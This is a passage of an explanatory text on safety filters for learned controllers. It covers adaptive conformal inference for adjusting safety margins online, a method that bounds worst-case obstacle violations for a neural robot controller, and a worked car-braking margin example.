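Calibration stops being valid when conditions change. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the margin while the system runs. An error occurs when the learned safety value turns out lower than predicted by more than the current margin. The method then lowers its tolerance p, which widens the margin:

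p ← p + λ(target − error), where error is 1 or 0.

If the target and the starting value of p are both 5% and λ = 0.05, an error lowers p by 4.75 percentage points and a correct prediction raises it by 0.25 points. After T steps, the average error rate is within 20/T of the target, so it is at most 7% after 1,000 steps but could be 25% after 100.

In two simulated driving tasks, this method had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft. It limits how often the learned value is wrong by too much, but the learned value may itself be a poor measure of the true danger. The limit is also a long-run average, which helps little when the first failure ends the run.

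### Accepting a limited violation

Some designs accept that the system may cross the threshold and limit how far it goes. In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) train a neural network to steer a robot among obstacles, using a known model of the robot's motion. They divide the robot's states into cells and, for each cell, calculate a region that contains everywhere the controller could take the robot from there. Training penalises any overlap between this region and the obstacles, and the program subdivides cells where overlap remains. The size of any overlap left at the end gives a worst-case bound on the violation in that part of the space. Unlike learning a barrier function from demonstrations, the method doesn't need dense data near the boundary.

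Such a bound is useful only if there is room between the threshold and the harm. The car's threshold lies 5 m before the wall. If the designer adds no further margin, errors of about 4.7 m under the barrier filter at 20 m/s would leave the car just short of the wall, but with the 8.5 m error that allows for full acceleration between measurements, the car could reach it.
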